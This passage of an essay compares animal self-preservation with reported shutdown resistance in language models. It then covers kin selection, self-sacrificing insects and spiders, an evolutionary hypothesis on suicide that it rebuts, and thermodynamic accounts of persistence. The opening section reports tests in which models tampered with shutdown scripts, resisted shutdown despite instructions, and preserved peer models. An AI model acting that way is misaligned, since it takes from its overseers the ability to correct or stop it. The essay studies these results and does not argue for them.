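# Self-preservation drives in living things and AI systems, and whether reasoning can override them

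## What a self-preservation drive is and what overriding it would mean

Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps an organism from harm or death. Almost every living thing shows it in some form, from bacteria that avoid damaging surroundings to animals that act on pain and fear. Human societies have made laws for the same purpose, such as those on seat belts and speed limits. Self-preservation has limits, since some animals die for their relatives and some people have chosen, after deliberation, to die for a cause or for strangers. In safety tests in the mid-2020s, some large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, interfered with attempts to switch them off. Researchers disagree about whether this has anything in common with an animal's urge to live. One can ask of both people and machines where such behaviour comes from, and whether an agent that reasons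 about its own motives can act against it.

The usual term, "survival instinct", covers several different things, and comparing two cases that look alike helps to distinguish them. A rabbit sees a fox and runs. A language model working through simple maths problems is warned that its computing environment will shut down if it tries the next one, and it tampers with the shutdown script and carries on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports experiments of this second kind, covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. In both cases the behaviour keeps something going that would otherwise have stopped. Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, compared the rabbit with the model in a September 2026 article in *The Conversation*, which the Romanian news site Digi24 has summarised, and he thinks the similarity is misleading.

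### Effect, drive and instrumental goal

His simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low, recharges and resumes cleaning. This alarms nobody, because the designers built the recharging in. The machine's continued operation is only an effect of what it does. If someone rewired the charger to destroy the vacuum, it would still dock, because it responds to a low battery and not to the prospect of its own destruction.

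A self-preservation drive is a standing internal disposition to act in ways that continue one's existence, which the agent does not have to derive each time from some other goal. The rabbit has one. Fear, pain and hunger protect it from a wide range of dangers, and it needs no idea of death and does not have to work out that being eaten would frustrate its other goals. The rabbit differs from the vacuum cleaner partly in the range of dangers it responds to, so there will be borderline cases. A machine with enough separate rules, such as avoiding stairs, water and people who might dismantle it, would start to look as if it had a self-preservation drive.

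The language model may fit neither description. Philosophers distinguish a final goal, which an agent wants for itself, from an instrumental goal, which it wants because it serves another. Someone with a letter to post wants a stamp, but only until the letter is posted, so we wouldn't say they have a drive to get stamps. Similarly, a model with maths problems to finish has an instrumental reason to stay on, whether or not it has any disposition to keep itself in existence. One way to test for such a disposition is to remove the task, or make it plain that shutdown matters more than the task, and see whether the model still resists.

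Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports something close to that test. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished, as one would expect of an instrumental goal. The much larger set of experiments found that some models kept resisting even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Marshall calls the reason an open question, which seems right. A drive would produce resistance that persists despite a clear instruction, but so would a tendency to weigh conflicting instructions badly.

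Much writing on AI uses "drive" both for wanting to survive for its own sake and for seeking survival as a means to other goals. The Future of Life Institute's *Could We Switch Off a Dangerous AI?* calls shutdown resistance one of several "basic drives" that AI systems are beginning to exhibit. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded from one test that AI systems "want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he answered by talking about agents that create subgoals. That is a different claim, and arguably the opposite one, since people mostly don't want to survive as a subgoal. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* also uses both notions. It refers to a "survival drive" and quotes Steven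 Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that surviving is "an important instrumental step" towards many goals.

The distinction between a drive and an instrumental goal matters because they should lead to different behaviour. An instrumental goal of staying on should lapse when the plan no longer needs it, while a drive should persist across tasks, even those where staying on doesn't help. An instrumental goal can become a drive, though. If training rewarded a system for staying operational in thousands of different tasks, the system might develop a disposition to stay operational regardless of the task, which would be a drive whatever its origin.

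According to a reply published by Human Progress, an outlet sceptical of the more alarming readings, models that resist shutdown in one set-up comply perfectly in another, depending on wording and framing, which suggests "brittle, local policy-following" and something like role-play. The argument has considerable force, but context-sensitivity alone doesn't rule out a drive. Rabbits, too, may freeze, bolt or go on eating depending on how close the fox is. A drive to continue existing should respond to threats to existence and be fairly indifferent to phrasing. The evidence on this is mixed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that resistance varied with whether the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message, which is hard to reconcile with a drive. Yet TRT World reports that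 the research group Palisade saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again.

A reason to survive is a consideration that would justify surviving, which is different from a drive or an instrumental goal. The rabbit runs whether or not anything justifies its survival. A person in despair may have excellent reasons to live even if they feel no urge to.

### Selection as a history

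A common argument, which would make these distinctions unnecessary, is that evolution made survival the first priority of every living thing, so anything that develops far enough will want to survive. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar claim in an interview with *The Economist*, saying that survival is the first thing practically any entity learns as it develops.

Marshall objects, according to Digi24, that this confuses how a trait evolved with an instruction to the animal. Through natural selection, traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Rabbits that ran from foxes tended to leave more descendants than rabbits that were slow to run, so many rabbits now run. Each inherits a body and nervous system that make it run from foxes, and running usually keeps it alive, but no rabbit was ever instructed to stay alive.

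In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" for processes directed towards an end that no one foresees or plans. Ernst Mayr later wanted to restrict the word to systems that operate on a coded program. His definition covers a rabbit, whose program is in its DNA, but also, awkwardly, a programmed vacuum cleaner. The term lets biologists discuss purpose without being accused of mysticism, but it does not distinguish drives from other processes directed towards an end.

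Suppose AI systems underwent something comparable to natural selection, with developers copying the models that perform well and dropping the rest. Marshall points out that we could not learn from this alone what continued operation means for an individual system. To learn that, we would still have to examine the system itself.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* goes further and argues that the thesis of instrumental convergence relies too heavily on the analogy with evolved organisms. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, including staying operational. The criticism seems to apply better to Harari, because the convergence thesis is about what is useful to an agent with a goal, and whether it is true doesn't depend on evolution. The essay also claims that properly designed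 AI systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. This claim bears on the thesis more directly, because resisting its controllers need not help a system achieve such a goal.

### What is being preserved

Self-preservation assumes a self, which is hard to identify even in the rabbit. The rabbit's body keeps replacing the matter it is made of. Marshall gives the example of the gut lining, which absorbs the rabbit's food and which the rabbit rebuilds every few days from that food. Only the activity of production and repair lasts. For the rabbit, staying alive means that this activity continues, and death is its irreversible end. *Modelling the Threat from AI* uses the language of systems biology to draw a similar contrast between organisms, which harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, and current AI systems, which pursue only goals that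 someone else has assigned.

A second candidate is the lineage of genes. Protecting the body usually protects the genes it carries, but sometimes an animal's death preserves more copies of those genes in its relatives than its survival would, and selection can then favour an animal that dies for its kin.

Anyone who claims that a language model tried to save itself has to say what it tried to save. A language model has more candidates for the self, and one often changes or ends while others continue. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. A running instance is one process on a computer, handling one conversation or task. A company may also give a model a role, such as answering the company's email, and may sell a whole line of models under one name. Stopping an instance leaves the weights untouched. Retraining changes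 the weights but may leave the role and the name as they were. Replacing a model with its successor ends its time in the role, while the product line continues and arguably benefits.

Hardly anyone has tested this directly. *Investigating Self-Preservation in LLMs*, an informal experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Claude's answers favoured the version then running and facing replacement, rather than Claude as a whole. The post predicts that a version that had already been upgraded would respond differently. The evidence is thin, but this is the right sort of question to ask a model.

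Marshall goes further and uses the contrast with organisms to argue against a self-preservation drive in AI models. He argues that a model that is switched off is not dead, and Harari himself conceded that it is unclear what death would mean for an AI. Nor does a model keep itself alive by staying on, Marshall argues, since its activity does not build or repair the hardware it runs on. These points are true of present systems, and they show that a model has something different at stake from a rabbit, and perhaps much less. They do not rule out a self-preservation drive, because a disposition to keep one's weights from deletion would be such a drive even in a system that repairs nothing. Marshall also observes that interfering with the shutdown in the tests let the models continue their task and led to no further effort to keep themselves running. This does count against a drive, though he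 accepts that the behaviour could still be dangerous.

### What an override requires

Suppose a ship's engineer is in a flooding compartment. He is frightened and badly wants to climb the ladder. He notices the fear, asks himself whether he should act on it, decides that the passengers need another ten minutes of pumping, and stays. He has overridden the drive, meaning that a conclusion he reached by reflective reasoning led him to act against it while it was still active.

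Reflective reasoning here means that an agent considers its own motives and asks whether to act on them. If the engineer had only calculated how fast the water was rising and how long he needed to reach the deck, his reasoning would have served the drive and would not have been reflective.

A genuine override therefore has to meet three conditions:

- the drive is active at the time;
- the agent acts against it;
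- reflective reasoning makes the difference, so that without it the agent would have done what the drive favours.

The second condition rules out mere disapproval. An engineer who concludes that he should stay but climbs the ladder anyway has not overridden his drive. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because an argument can accompany an act without producing it. The engineer might have stayed out of pride anyway and composed the argument about the passengers while he pumped. That would be rationalisation, reasoning that justifies what a drive or bias already favours. The same doubt applies to a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. A model may write a good argument for accepting shutdown and then accept it for an unrelated reason. To test whether the reasoning caused the behaviour, an experimenter would have to alter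 the reasoning, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changed.

Several things look like override but fail one of the conditions. The most common is one drive outweighing another. A teenager who is afraid to jump off a high rock into the sea may do it because his friends are watching. He acts against his fear without reflecting, because his wish for their admiration is stronger. Under the definition, reasoning can override a drive even if it needs the help of a desire. The engineer, for example, may have been moved by the argument only because he cared about the passengers. The definition requires that he would have left if he had not reasoned as he did, whereas the teenager's jump did not depend on reasoning.

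Sometimes the drive is absent. The dodo evolved without natural predators and showed no fear of the people who came to kill it, so a dodo that stood still in front of a sailor was not overcoming an urge to flee. Similarly, an AI model that lets someone switch it off may never have had any inclination to stay on. If so, its compliance is not evidence of whether reasoning can override such an inclination.

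Training can also remove a drive. A parachutist may have to override her fear on her first jump, but by her five-hundredth she may have no fear left to override. Developers would do much the same to a model if they trained it until it had no tendency to keep itself running. They might well prefer this to an override, because it would not depend on the model reaching the right conclusion every time.

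Overriding a drive is hardest to distinguish from redirecting it to a larger self. A father who runs back into a burning house for his daughter is acting on the drive, not against it, if the disposition that normally protects his own life also covers his family. Fortune (2026) reports an apparent parallel in University of California research on "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing a human pattern of protecting loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Only some of this would count as redirection, because an aversion to harming others is a separate motive. If a model put itself at risk because of that aversion, one motive would be outweighing another.

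Redirection can also be used to rule out overrides by definition. If the self can include whatever an agent dies for, every sacrifice counts as self-preservation. Deciding beforehand what the self includes, based on what the agent ordinarily protects without having to think about it, avoids this problem. By that test, the father's self would include his daughter, but the engineer's would not include his passengers, whom he may never have met.

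## Why natural selection favours survival, and when it favours self-sacrifice

The father who runs back into the burning house has a disposition that protects his daughter's life as well as his own, and natural selection could easily have produced it. A gene spreads when the animals that carry it leave more copies of it than other animals leave of the alternatives. An animal has to be alive to breed, so genes that help it survive, by making it flee, hide or heal, have usually spread. But a gene that doubled an animal's lifespan and also made it sterile would disappear within a generation, unless the longer life helped the animal's relatives.

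Natural selection therefore favours survival only to the extent that it helps an animal pass on copies of its genes. Biologists measure part of this effect by reproductive value, the number of future offspring an individual can still expect. A young adult rabbit has a higher reproductive value than an old one, so a fox that kills the young adult would usually prevent more gene copies from being passed on.

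An individual's genes are also passed on through its relatives, which carry many of the same genes. Inclusive fitness measures an individual's effect on the number of copies of its genes passed on, both through its own offspring and through relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964, and *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) quotes his definition in full. It is the number of adult offspring an individual produces, without the effects of help or harm from its neighbours, plus a fraction of the help or harm it does to them. The fraction is their relatedness to the individual: 1 for clones, one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins. Leaving out the neighbours' effects prevents double counting. If a bird helps to raise its sister's chicks, the extra chicks count towards the helper's inclusive fitness,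 so they must not also count towards the sister's.

### Hamilton's rule

Suppose an animal carries one copy of a rare gene that inclines it to save its siblings at its own expense. By dying it gives up *c* offspring. Each of these had a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so the animal gives up *c*/2 copies. Its siblings, meanwhile, have *b* more offspring between them than they would have had. A full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the gene and passes it to each of its offspring with a further chance of one-half, so the extra offspring carry *b*/4 copies on average. The gene spreads if *b*/4 is greater than *c*/2, which is the same as *b*/2 being greater than *c*. Writing *r* for relatedness, instead of the one-half that applies to siblings, gives Hamilton's rule. A costly act spreads when

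*rb* > *c*.

Suppose an animal that can expect 2 more offspring could die to save three full siblings who can also expect 2 each. The benefit *b* is 6 offspring and the relatedness *r* is 0.5, so *rb* is 3. This exceeds the 2 offspring the animal gives up, so selection favours dying. With only two full siblings, *rb* would be 2 and selection would favour neither choice. With three half-siblings, it would be 1.5 and selection would favour staying alive. These figures assume the siblings would certainly have died without help. If each of the three full siblings had an even chance of surviving anyway, *b* would fall to 3 and *rb* to 1.5, too little for selection to favour dying. It would still be enough in an older animal that could expect only one more offspring.

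Selection preserves dispositions that satisfied the inequality often enough among an animal's ancestors, so the animal does not have to calculate anything. These dispositions may no longer satisfy the inequality when circumstances change.

Wild and West derive the rule more generally. They treat an individual's reproductive success, compared with the average, as the sum of the effects of its own behaviour and its social partner's. An altruist's own behaviour lowers its success by *c*, and an altruistic partner raises it by *b*. Because relatives share genes, a partner related to an altruist also tends to be more altruistic than average, by a fraction *r* of the altruist's own excess. So altruists out-reproduce the average when *rb* − *c* is positive.

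Biologists still disagree about how to measure fitness when animals help their relatives. Fromhage and Jennions claim that inclusive fitness cannot explain extreme altruism, including whether an animal should die for its siblings, and propose replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness". In one of their examples, a species breeds in pairs, and one partner produces 2 offspring only if the other helps. On their reading, Hamilton's definition removes every effect of the partner, so breeding scores zero and helping scores 2*r*, which would imply that everyone should help and no one should breed. Wild and West reply that the definition removes only the ways in which an individual's social surroundings differ from the population average, so the help that every breeder normally receives still counts. Their reply seems right, and if so, the objection applies to a version of the theory that Hamilton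 did not hold.

### Workers that die for the colony

A worker in a colony of bees, ants or termites typically never has offspring. Her reproductive value, and therefore *c*, is close to zero, so almost any benefit to her relatives satisfies the rule. When she dies, the colony loses the work she would have done, which reduces *b*, but only slightly if there are many other workers. *Appetite for self-destruction* (Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an attack that kills twenty bees, which is 0.2% of the workers in a colony of 10,000 but 20% in a colony of 100.

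For their own study, the researchers tested stingless bees in Brazil, which defend their nests by biting. They waved a small black felt flag within five centimetres of the nest entrance for up to a minute and recorded whether the bees attacked it, how many did and for how long. They ran 302 tests on 59 colonies of twelve species. Three species never attacked, while one *Trigona fuscipennis* worker held on to the flag for almost 52 minutes.

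The researchers then tested thirty bees from each of the six most aggressive species to see whether they would let go to save themselves. They first brushed each biting bee with a paintbrush for five seconds, which did it no harm. If the bee was still biting, they gripped its wings with forceps and pulled until it either released the flag or was too badly damaged to fly home. They counted the second outcome as self-sacrifice. Some bees in all six species held on, from 7% in the least suicidal species to 83% in *Trigona hyalinata*, and the three *Trigona* species had the highest rates.

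*Trigona* also has the largest colonies of the bees in the study, as expected if a large colony loses less when a worker dies. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because three species of one genus may resemble each other for many reasons, and Shackleton and colleagues did not formally analyse colony size. It is also unclear what made the bees hold on. Many were so engrossed in biting that they did not try to evade the brush or the forceps. They may have had no urge to escape at that moment, in which case they were not acting against a drive. Selection would favour holding on just as readily whether or not the bees had to overcome such an urge.

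The usual form of Hamilton's rule treats *b* as a fixed amount that each act adds, and the bees show the limit of this. A single bite is unlikely to drive an intruder away, and a good defence needs a mass attack, so the benefit of one bee's death depends on how many others are attacking. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) derives a family of rules that let fitness depend on social behaviour in more complicated ways, with the simple rules as special cases. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) describes this work as the beginnings of a theory of nonlinear cooperation.

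A honeybee worker dies when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of her body. The detached sting keeps pulsating, delivers more venom and releases a chemical alarm to other bees. The queen has a smoother sting with smaller barbs and can in principle use it repeatedly, as Giehr and Heinze (2018) point out in *Queens stay, workers leave*. Workers of some South-East Asian ants have enlarged glands full of sticky, irritant fluid. In fights over territory, they rupture their own body wall and kill or repel their rivals with the fluid, according to Laciny, Zettel and colleagues (2018), in *Colobopsis explodens sp. n., model species for studies on “exploding ants”*. No one has seen a queen do this. In the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, some workers close the nest from the outside each evening and most of them are dead by morning, according to Sun, Haynes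 and Zhou (2018), in *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects*.

Comparing queens with workers tests the theory well because they live in the same nest and differ mainly in reproductive value. Giehr and Heinze infected both with a lethal fungus in the ant *Temnothorax crassispinus*. Over the next 75 days, 158 of 196 infected workers died, and all 158 left the nest first, which probably protects their nestmates from infection. Six of eight infected queens died, all inside the nest.

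One part of the result went against the researchers' expectations. In colonies without a queen, a few workers begin to lay eggs. Because these workers have some reproductive value, Giehr and Heinze expected them to stay in the nest as queens do, but they left like the other workers. It is also unclear how a dying queen with a contagious fungus helps her genes by staying among her daughters. Giehr and Heinze suggest that queens may stay because they have some chance of recovery, or that established queens may have lost the ability to leave.

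A second experiment suggests that self-sacrifice can depend on the chance of recovery. In the ant *Lasius neglectus*, workers kill pupae with deadly infections before the fungus can spread. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, found that infected worker pupae prompt workers to kill them. The pupae produced more of two chemicals on their surface, but only when workers were present to detect them. When the researchers coated healthy pupae with extract from signalling ones, workers opened their cocoons more often, which is the first step in killing them. Infected queen pupae did not signal, but they had stronger immune defences and were bringing the infection under control, while in the worker pupae it kept growing. The queen pupae's failure to signal may therefore not have harmed the colony. It is unknown whether a queen pupa would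 signal an infection she could not control.

Self-destructive behaviour need not benefit the animal's own genes. Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich (2013), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide*, describe rats infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which lose their fear of cat odour and become attracted to it. The parasite can complete its life cycle only in cats, so the rat's behaviour benefits the parasite's genes. The dying ants seem to be a different case, since Giehr and Heinze cite earlier experiments as evidence that the fungus does not drive them out.

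### Dying for one's own offspring

Dying can also help an animal reproduce, even when it saves no relatives. During mating, the male Australian redback spider positions himself above the female's jaws, and she often begins to eat him. *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (Andrade, 1996) found that males that were eaten copulated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males that survived. Females that had eaten their first mate were also more likely to reject the next.

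The male gives up any later matings in exchange, but he could expect few of them. Andrade's laboratory at the University of Toronto Scarborough estimates that cannibalised males have about a twofold paternity advantage, and explains that males rarely mate more than once even if they survive, because so many die while searching for females. If a survivor had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of a second mating as good as his first, he would expect 1.2 times as many offspring as from his first mating alone, while an eaten male would expect twice as many. With a twofold advantage for eaten males, surviving would leave more offspring only if a survivor could expect, on average, more than one further mating as good as his first.

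Female redbacks eat the male in 65% of matings, according to Andrade (2003), in *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*. *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* reports that male redbacks and brown widows also mate with immature females, without the somersault that puts them within reach of the fangs. In the wasp spider, *Argiope bruennichi*, another species whose females eat their mates, Uhl, Zimmer and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting a moment of weakness*, found that 97% of males survived mating with a female that was moulting and largely immobile, against 20% in ordinary matings. Males that mated with moulting females had similar paternity at much lower risk, so being small and having a dangerous mate do not fully explain the redback's behaviour.

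Males of two hermit spider species amputate one or both of their own sperm-transferring organs during mating, according to *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, a 2026 review of animals that breed once and die. A male that has lost both can never mate again, so natural selection favours his survival only weakly after that.

### Cells and clones

The most common self-sacrifice in nature happens inside bodies. In programmed cell death, a cell dismantles itself in an orderly series of steps, as the cells between the fingers of a human embryo do. The cells of a body are near-perfect clones, so *r* is 1. Only the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm can have descendants that outlive the body, so *c* is close to zero for all the others. A gene that makes damaged or unneeded skin cells die therefore spreads if their death helps the body reproduce. Sun and colleagues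 compare a colony's steady loss of workers to this turnover of cells.

Slime moulds show an intermediate stage. The cells of *Dictyostelium discoideum* live independently until they starve, then gather with their kin into a single structure. Some form a sterile stalk, and others become spores that can travel to new food. A stalk cell gives up more than a skin cell does, because it might have become a spore.

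A female of the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* usually lays one male and one female egg in a moth's egg, and each wasp egg divides into between 1,000 and 2,000 identical embryos. Female soldier larvae then kill most of the males. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male larvae* (Otsuki, Uka and colleagues, 2019) argues that this benefits the victims' genes. A few males can fertilise all the females, and each dead male leaves food and space for another female with whom his surviving clones can mate. In the paper's model, the best death rate is about 94–98% of the males, which agrees well with the number of males that emerge.

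Yet the male larvae often hide from the soldiers. Otsuki and colleagues suggest that the males hide because a few of them need to survive. Earlier researchers interpreted the killings as a conflict between brothers and sisters, and the hiding fits that interpretation at least as well. Another possibility is that the males have an ordinary tendency to avoid attackers, and that selection never removed it because enough of them die anyway.

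### When the cost exceeds the benefit

Relatedness (*r*) cannot be more than 1, so *rb* can be greater than *c* only if the benefit to relatives (*b*) is greater than the cost to the animal (*c*). Biologists long took this to mean that an animal might give up 2 offspring so that its relatives could have 6, but would never give up more offspring than its relatives gained. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022) show in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* that this limit can fail when relatives compete with each other.

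Their argument depends on a population of fixed size, in which every offspring that one animal loses leaves room for someone else's. Suppose that an actor pays a cost *C* to give a recipient a benefit *B*. The actor's neighbours then gain *C* between them, because they face less competition. The recipient's neighbours lose *B*, because they face more. One must weight each of these effects by the probability that the animals concerned share the actor's gene. Call this *Q* for the recipient, *Q*ₐ for the actor's neighbours and *Q*ᵣ for the recipient's neighbours. The act spreads when

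−*C* + *QB* + *Q*ₐ*C* − *Q*ᵣ*B* > 0,

or, after rearranging, when *C* is less than *B* × (*Q* − *Q*ᵣ)/(1 − *Q*ₐ).

Krupp and Maciejewski give an example in which the actor lives among close kin (*Q*ₐ = 0.8) and helps another close relative (*Q* = 0.8), who then moves away to live among strangers (*Q*ᵣ = 0). The fraction is then 0.8/0.2, so selection favours the act even when the actor loses up to four times what the recipient gains. If the actor loses 3 and the recipient gains 1, the actor gets back 0.8 through the recipient and 2.4 through the neighbours who take up the room it leaves, for a net gain of 0.2. The recipient gains at the strangers' expense. If the recipient stays at home instead, *Q*ᵣ is also 0.8, the fraction is zero, and selection does not favour the act, however little the actor loses.

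So the actor has to stay while the recipient leaves, and the actor's neighbours have to be close kin while the recipient's new neighbours must not be. The actor also needs some way of telling who will leave, such as whether the recipient has wings. Krupp and Maciejewski examined fifteen combinations of circumstances and information, and only three allowed a cost greater than the benefit. One of the three was spite, in which an animal harms itself to harm a non-relative. They assume that the animals reproduce asexually, and they accept that sexual reproduction would make neighbours less alike and that suitable conditions are probably rare.

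Slime moulds and insect colonies are plausible candidates, since stalk cells and workers stay put while spores and young queens disperse. But no one has shown that the costs exceed the benefits in either. In insects, the large cost would be sterility itself. An ant that has developed as a worker has few offspring left to lose, so the ordinary rule is enough to explain her death in a fight.

### De Catanzaro's hypothesis about people

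The psychologist Denys de Catanzaro applied the same reasoning to human self-preservation. According to Aubin and colleagues, his formula adds the offspring a person can still expect to the effect of their continued life on each relative's expected offspring, weighted by relatedness. He proposed that the drive to stay alive should be strong when this total is high and weaker when it is low. This goes further than the familiar idea that animals take more risks when they have less to lose. In a highly social species, the total could in theory be negative if someone had a low reproductive value and their relatives had fewer children because they had to care for that person.

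There is only weak evidence in people for the hypothesis that natural selection can favour suicide when a person's death would leave their relatives with more descendants. Studies have found that suicidal thoughts are correlated with social isolation and with feeling like a burden on one's family. But these studies measured what people believed about themselves while in distress, not whether their relatives would actually have more descendants if they died.

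Mental disorder is present in the great majority of suicides. Aubin and colleagues explain that depression draws people's attention to negative information about themselves, which leads them to overestimate how much of a burden they are. Anyone who believes that their family would be better off without them is therefore likely to be mistaken, even though depression can make the belief feel certain. Depression is treatable, and a doctor or a crisis line can help.

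The same bias better explains the correlation. If depression causes both the feeling of being a burden and the suicidal thoughts, the two will occur together whether or not selection ever favoured self-sacrifice in humans. De Catanzaro's hypothesis also doesn't easily explain suicide among healthy young people, whose reproductive value is high. Aubin and colleagues think these suicides are more likely to come from malfunctions in evolved mechanisms. Even for people with serious physical illness, they argue, modern welfare systems spread the cost of care so widely that virtually no genes would benefit from a suicide. They call most of the evolutionary explanations in their review, including this one, largely speculative. The formula also has to include the harm that a death does to the family left behind.

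Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not give anyone a reason to die. It concerns how strong a drive selection might have produced, and the number of descendants a person can expect does not measure what their life is worth, to them or to anyone else.

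## Whether thermodynamics explains the drive to persist

Natural selection acts only on things that already hold together long enough to reproduce, so it cannot fully explain why organisms last. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how physics and chemistry could account for what happens inside a living organism, particularly how it stays ordered while disorder increases around it. Later researchers have tried to answer him with general laws. Some write as if the same laws explained why living things strive to stay alive, which is a further claim.

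### Entropy and steady states

Entropy measures how many arrangements of a thing's atoms would look the same from outside. The atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium can form a lifeless soup in vastly more ways than they can form a living cell. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) cites an estimate that about one arrangement in 2 to the power of 46 million is alive. Random jostling therefore breaks cells down and practically never assembles them.

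According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a thing and its surroundings does not fall. A cell can still lower its own entropy if it raises that of its surroundings by at least as much. Lowering entropy by one bit, the uncertainty in a coin toss, releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. To do this, the cell needs free energy, which is energy that can do work. Sugar and oxygen together hold a lot of free energy, whereas heat spread evenly through a room holds none.

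*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes the traditional way to calculate an open system's entropy change, which is to add the entropy the system produces internally to the entropy that flows across its boundary. If the outflow matches the production, the system's entropy stays constant. Physicists call this a steady state away from equilibrium. Similarly, a bath with the tap running and the plug out can stay at the same level while its water is constantly replaced. At equilibrium the flows have stopped, which for an organism means death.

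The second law permits life but doesn't single it out. A candle flame, like a living thing, is a steady state away from equilibrium. A hurricane is too for a few days, running on energy that passes from a warm ocean to cold air. Neither does anything to avoid its end. A thermostat responds to disturbances, but it regulates the room's temperature and does not protect itself. A bacterium can swim towards food, and it is the only one of these four examples with a plausible claim to even a simple drive to persist. A physical theory of that drive should distinguish the bacterium from the other three.

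### England's bound on self-replication

The physicist Jeremy England started from the fact that the laws governing atoms work equally well in reverse. If a change from one exact arrangement of atoms to another releases heat *Q*, it is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as probable as the reverse change. A process that gives off a lot of heat therefore hardly ever runs backwards.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a preprint of a paper that he published in 2013, extends this from exact arrangements to groups of them. Let I stand for every arrangement that a microbiologist would count as one bacterium in a broth, and II for what that broth has become one division time later, usually two bacteria and less food. If π is the probability of passing from one group to the other, then

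Δ*s* ≥ ln [π(I→II) / π(II→I)],

where Δ*s* is the total entropy produced, in units of *k*. For something that copies itself at rate *g* and turns back into its raw materials at rate *δ*, this becomes

Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*).

The faster a thing copies itself and the more durable the copies are, the more entropy it must produce. England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. He calculated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, more than the same reaction releases, so DNA could not copy itself at that speed that way. To find the minimum for *E. coli*, he estimated the chance that all of the cell's roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds would break within one 20-minute division. On the preprint's figures, the bacterium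 gives off less than three times the minimum heat.

Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that *δ* cannot be the rate at which bacteria die. If it were, England's result would be remarkable. In England's derivation, *δ* is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the materials it came from. Suppose a molecule X helps to convert raw material A into more X. X also helps the reverse reaction, which converts X back into A, and speeds up both directions by the same factor. If most new copies are made with the help of existing X, most reversals must happen with its help too. These assisted reversals need two copies to meet, so their rate rises with the square of the number of copies. The rate per copy therefore changes with the number of copies, so there is no fixed *δ* to put into the formula.

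Real organisms avoid this because they don't decay back into their starting materials, such as sugar and oxygen for a bacterium. Death and replication are separate processes, and no general law links their rates. Kolchinsky shows that the bound is very weak at the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. A bacterium must then produce at least 7.6 units of entropy to copy itself, but it actually produces about 330 billion. Splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, produces about 20 units.

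England assumed that reversal is always slower than ordinary decay, which would make his estimates safe, but this assumption can fail for RNA. When one by-product of copying is plentiful, reversal can proceed at a nucleotide a minute, compared with the four years that England used for ordinary decay. Kolchinsky's objection seems to rule out the bound as a law of growth and death, but it doesn't affect the more general inequality. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) had already rederived England's underlying relation in a different way and concluded that it rests on serious physical ideas.

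Even the general inequality does not involve a drive. A flame that lights a second candle copies itself and produces plenty of entropy without any drive to persist. England points out that a physicist can attribute no more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to those of the sugar it eats, and that a process is "self-replication" only once an observer has decided what counts as a copy.

In 2015 England proposed a bolder idea, which he called dissipative adaptation. He suggested that matter that keeps receiving energy from an outside source tends to drift into arrangements that absorbed and gave off a lot of energy as they formed. A cluster of molecules that absorbs a burst of energy may cross a barrier into a new shape, and once the energy has escaped as heat, the cluster can't easily cross back. Over time, the matter might come to look adapted to its energy source without reproduction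 or selection.

The inequality does not establish dissipative adaptation. It limits how probable a change is compared with its reversal, but does not determine which of many possible changes will happen first. A system can also give off a lot of heat without forming any lasting structure, as a burning candle does. The support for dissipative adaptation comes mostly from simulations and simple driven systems in the laboratory, which are very different from the adaptations of living things. Even if the idea is right, it explains how matter might come to fit its surroundings, which does not require a drive to persist. A hurricane, for example, fits its surroundings very well but does nothing to avoid land, where it would weaken.

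### Making one's own parts

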